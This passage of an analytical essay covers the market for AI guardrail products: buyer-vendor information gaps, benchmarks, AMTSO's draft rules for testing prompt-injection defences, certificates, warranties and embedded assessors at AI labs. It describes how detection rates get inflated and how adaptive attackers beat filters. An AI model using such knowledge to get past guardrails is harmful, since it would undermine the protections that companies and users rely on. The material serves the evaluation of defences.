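The most detailed evidence comes from Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), for which Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people, about half of them chief information security officers. None referred to a common definition of how effective a security product is. More than half of the security officers mentioned peer advice as a key part of their buying decisions, while 35% mentioned certificates or standards and about 20% mentioned penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system. One technology chief estimated that 80% of organisations do not really investigate whether a tool works and that only 1% test it fully. Other interviewees broadly agreed, but these figures are still a guess.

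Full testing is expensive. A telecommunications company told Hubback that each detailed set of tests cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars. Meanwhile, six large security vendors spent about 41% of their revenue on sales and marketing in 2016–17.

The study has weaknesses. The security company Garrison Technology paid for Hubback's time, the interviewees were not a random sample, and Hubback presented the economic explanation to them before they endorsed it. The meaning of its best-known figure also changed when Hubback repeated it. In the written report, 90% of participants thought that security technology was not as effective as it needs to be. eSecurity Planet's *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results* reports that Hubback later said at a conference that 90% had told him products did not deliver what vendors claim. That is a stronger claim, because a product can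 work as advertised and still not meet a buyer's needs.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) reports similar evidence from a survey that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from Forrester. Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. If companies cannot tell how well their controls work after years of use, they are unlikely to know before they buy. Grigg, who wrote the post, notes that the survey does not show whether sellers know any better.

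These studies predate guardrails for language models. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached* covers a more recent report on AI tools for security operations centres, which drew on more than 30 vendor briefings and on interviews with users. Vendors promised autonomous investigations and far less work for analysts, but users described something different.

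### What guardrail buyers can find out

Guardrail buyers are better informed than the used-car buyers in Akerlof's model. They can run a trial, read a public benchmark and cancel a subscription that disappoints them. But trials and subscriptions reveal false alarms more readily than misses, so competition should push vendors to reduce false alarms first. Kang and colleagues' results fit this prediction, but Check Point's strict default setting does not.

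Good products have not disappeared either. Alibaba and IBM, whose models were among the best at spotting harmful requests in BELLS-O, give those models away, so falling prices cannot drive them out. NeuralTrust voluntarily publishes its weak results. Akerlof's model therefore describes the pressure on vendors better than it describes the present market. That pressure is probably greatest on claims about misses, which are the hardest for buyers to check.

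### Benchmarks and the antivirus precedent

A public benchmark gives every buyer the same comparison for free, but someone has to fund it. BELLS-O had a government grant. Vendors run other benchmarks, including the AI Guardrails Index, where the owner's products rank first in most categories. Waibl and colleagues criticise CircleGuardBench for combining accuracy, speed and resistance to attack into a single score, because a buyer with a strict limit on delay cannot use that score to tell which product to choose.

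Vendors can train on a benchmark once its questions are public. Keeping the questions secret, as Lakera does with PINT, prevents this but also stops outsiders from checking the labels. BELLS-O is a compromise, with datasets that researchers can request.

Antivirus companies faced similar problems and, in 2008, founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) with test laboratories. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out what testers and vendors must tell each other. On 2 September 2026, the organisation adopted guidance on products that protect AI agents, according to AMTSO's *Documents*.

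AMTSO's June draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), addresses several tricks that inflate detection rates. Under the draft, testers should first confirm that an attack works when the product is off. They should not credit the product when the model itself refuses, and they should count attacks that the product detects but does not stop separately from those it prevents. They should also measure false positives, record versions and settings, and report how results vary between repeated runs. If vendors supply test attacks, those from any single vendor should not dominate the test.

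The first two rules can change a result considerably. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks on the travel company's assistant. Without a filter, 60 succeed and the model refuses the other 40. With the filter on, 15 succeed. A seller could advertise that 85% of attacks failed. The draft rules exclude the 40 attacks that failed without the filter, so the filter is credited with stopping 45 of 60, or 75%.

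The draft's contributors include test laboratories and antivirus makers such as F-Secure and Gen Digital. Vendors know how products fail in practice, but they also benefit from rules their products can pass. The list includes nobody from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Check Point, so the largest guardrail sellers may feel little obligation to follow the guidance.

One laboratory has adapted antivirus testing to guardrails. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) covers prompt injection, data leaks and false positives, among other things, but excludes products sold only as firewalls for agents. SecureIQLab argues that neither marketing claims nor limited trials can reliably establish how well a product works. It has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells testing, but Liu's results support its point about trials. The methodology also includes an opt-out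 policy. If vendors that expect a poor score can withdraw, buyers will see mostly good scores.

Published antivirus test results can also leave out failures. AV-Comparatives certified six products in its 2025 anti-tampering test but did not name those that failed, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Six Cybersecurity Products Achieve AV-Comparatives' 2025 Anti-Tampering Certification* (2025). A buyer therefore cannot tell whether an uncertified product failed or was never tested.

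*Cyberattacks ransomware and infostealers hijacking a Windows automation tool* (2026) explains that AV-TEST updates the attacks in its advanced test every two months. AV-TEST tested 17 products in the March/April round. A similar schedule would suit guardrails that vendors update daily, but the tests would still not reproduce an attacker who studies one product, which is Grigg's objection to standard tests.

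Buyers could pay for deeper tests together. Debate Security gives the example of an attacker who spends $500,000 looking for a weakness in one product, while each company that uses it spends $10,000 on testing. Fifty such companies could match the attacker's budget by sharing one test, but each would prefer to let the other 49 pay. Vendors can afford tests more easily, and they already support some of the work. F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported a white paper on guardrail testing that NSS Labs published in March 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK.

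### What a certificate covers

A certificate reduces a test's results to a pass, which suits buyers who cannot interpret a report. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a Danish study of how software firms demonstrate their security to business clients, participants considered both certificates and test reports effective. But they noted that reports require a knowledgeable reader and can be expensive to produce.

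Buyers have to check what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures, so a vendor can hold the certificate whether its filter catches 60% of attacks or 98%. Debate Security found the same problem with older standards, which often assess a company's processes rather than how well its product works.

Who pays also affects how strict the assessment is. Anderson contrasts the American "Orange Book" scheme, in which the government evaluated the products it planned to use, with the European scheme that followed and the later international Common Criteria, in which the vendor chose and paid a commercial laboratory. Vendors could then shop for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. In theory, a lax laboratory could lose its licence, but Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and did not find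 the result satisfactory in any of them. Disputed cases are likely to be the worst ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often such evaluations go wrong.

Secrecy may be less of an obstacle to checking claims than it appears. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), an interview study, found that vendors could be fairly open with evaluators about their intellectual property. Frequent updates are a bigger problem for guardrails, because a certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested.

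### Insurance and warranties

An insurer that charged less to companies with better filters would have a financial reason to find out which filters work. Debate Security found little of this in 2020. Its interviewees thought insurers wrote many policies without a detailed assessment, which they could do because cover was weak and payouts were heavily capped. Insurers also backed some vendors' product warranties on the strength of marketing material. Buyers can't judge quality from such a warranty, because any vendor can get one.

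Insurers of AI systems face a version of Akerlof's problem in which the customer knows more than the insurer. A company that gives its agents broad permissions and rarely checks what they do has the most reason to buy cover. If the insurer cannot identify such companies, it has to charge everyone more, and careful customers may leave.

A warranty can reveal quality if it costs a bad vendor more than a good one. Suppose the two vendors from the earlier example each charge $100,000 a year and promise to pay $200 for every missed attack that succeeds. A customer receives 1,000 attacks a month, and 40% of missed attacks succeed.

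| Per customer and year | Careful vendor (2% missed) | Careless vendor (20% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 96 | 960 |
| Payouts with no exclusions | $19,200 | $192,000 |
| Profit or loss | $10,800 profit | $112,000 loss |
| Payouts if exclusions remove 90% of claims | $1,920 | $19,200 |
| Profit | $28,080 | $60,800 |

A buyer can rely on the promise as a sign of quality if it has no exclusions, because only the careful vendor can afford to make it. The exclusions allow the careless vendor to make the same promise and earn more than twice as much.

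A buyer offered a warranty should work out which attacks would lead to a payment. The warranty might exclude customers who run the filter in a mode that only logs attacks, or who change its default settings. It might also exclude "novel" attacks, which would rule out most attacks by adaptive attackers, or require proof that the missed attack caused the loss. An annual cap limits what the vendor can lose, however badly the filter performs. Some exclusions are reasonable, because a customer with full cover might stop taking precautions or even stage an attack. But a vendor that advertises a "$1 million guarantee" and excludes novel attacks has promised little about the attacks that matter most.

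### Assessors inside the company

An assessor inside a company can see internal test results and records that the company would not give to a customer, while an outside tester sees only what the product does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish.

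OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These limits let a company shape what the public learns. It can keep an awkward subject out of the agreed scope, and a delayed report may describe a model that customers have stopped using. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the assessors' power, because bank examiners work for a government that can penalise the bank, whereas AI assessors work at the company's invitation. An assessor can reduce these problems by publishing the scope and marking every redaction.

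Both arrangements concern companies that develop leading AI models, but a vendor that sells only guardrails could use the idea on a smaller scale. Nobody outside Check Point can verify Lakera's advertised false-positive rate of 0.01% "in production", because the evidence is customers' private messages. An assessor with access could read a random sample of them, count the false alarms and publish only the totals.

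### A claim that a buyer can check

Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) advises buyers to ask what an accuracy figure measures, whether attackers could adapt and who validated the result. A vendor could answer those questions before anyone asks. Instead of "ShieldBot stops every attack," its maker might publish the following paragraph, in which all details are invented:

> ShieldBot 3.2 looks for prompt injections in English documents that customers send to a service assistant. In October 2026, we paid Northfield Labs to test it at the default setting. Northfield wrote the test attacks, did not share them with us, and confirmed that each one worked without ShieldBot. ShieldBot blocked 1,840 of 2,000 attacks (92.0%, 95% interval 90.7% to 93.1%) and wrongly blocked 100 of 10,000 ordinary documents (1.0%, interval 0.8% to 1.2%). In a separate test, skilled attackers saw what ShieldBot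 blocked and had 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks. They succeeded at 31 (62%, interval 48% to 74%). ShieldBot is weakest against instructions split across several documents, and it does not check images. We will repeat both tests after every major update.

Publishing this has disadvantages for the vendor. A competitor that advertises 99.8% will look better, and its sales staff will quote the vendor's 62%. Attackers can learn from the list of weak areas where to look, though not what to write, and AMTSO's draft lets testers redact details that would reveal what to write. The vendor also has to pay for new tests as the product changes.

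In return, the vendor gets evidence it can show a regulator, and its customers know which other protections they need. Vendors may lose fewer sales than they fear by admitting limits. The security chief of a global bank told Debate Security that more openness about a product's limits "wouldn't necessarily stop the sale" and would help the bank use the product better.

The paragraph is also hard for a careless vendor to copy. Anyone can print "98%", but a vendor that invented a result from a named laboratory would risk a public denial. In the earlier example, buyers who could recognise the careful vendor's filter would pay up to $100,000 for it instead of $70,000, so a credible test would be worth up to $30,000 a year per customer to that vendor. A vendor with 50 customers could gain up to $1.5 million a year, enough for several rounds of expensive testing. A start-up with five customers could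 gain up to $150,000, which might not cover one round. Smaller vendors would need a shared test, or customers willing to help pay for it.
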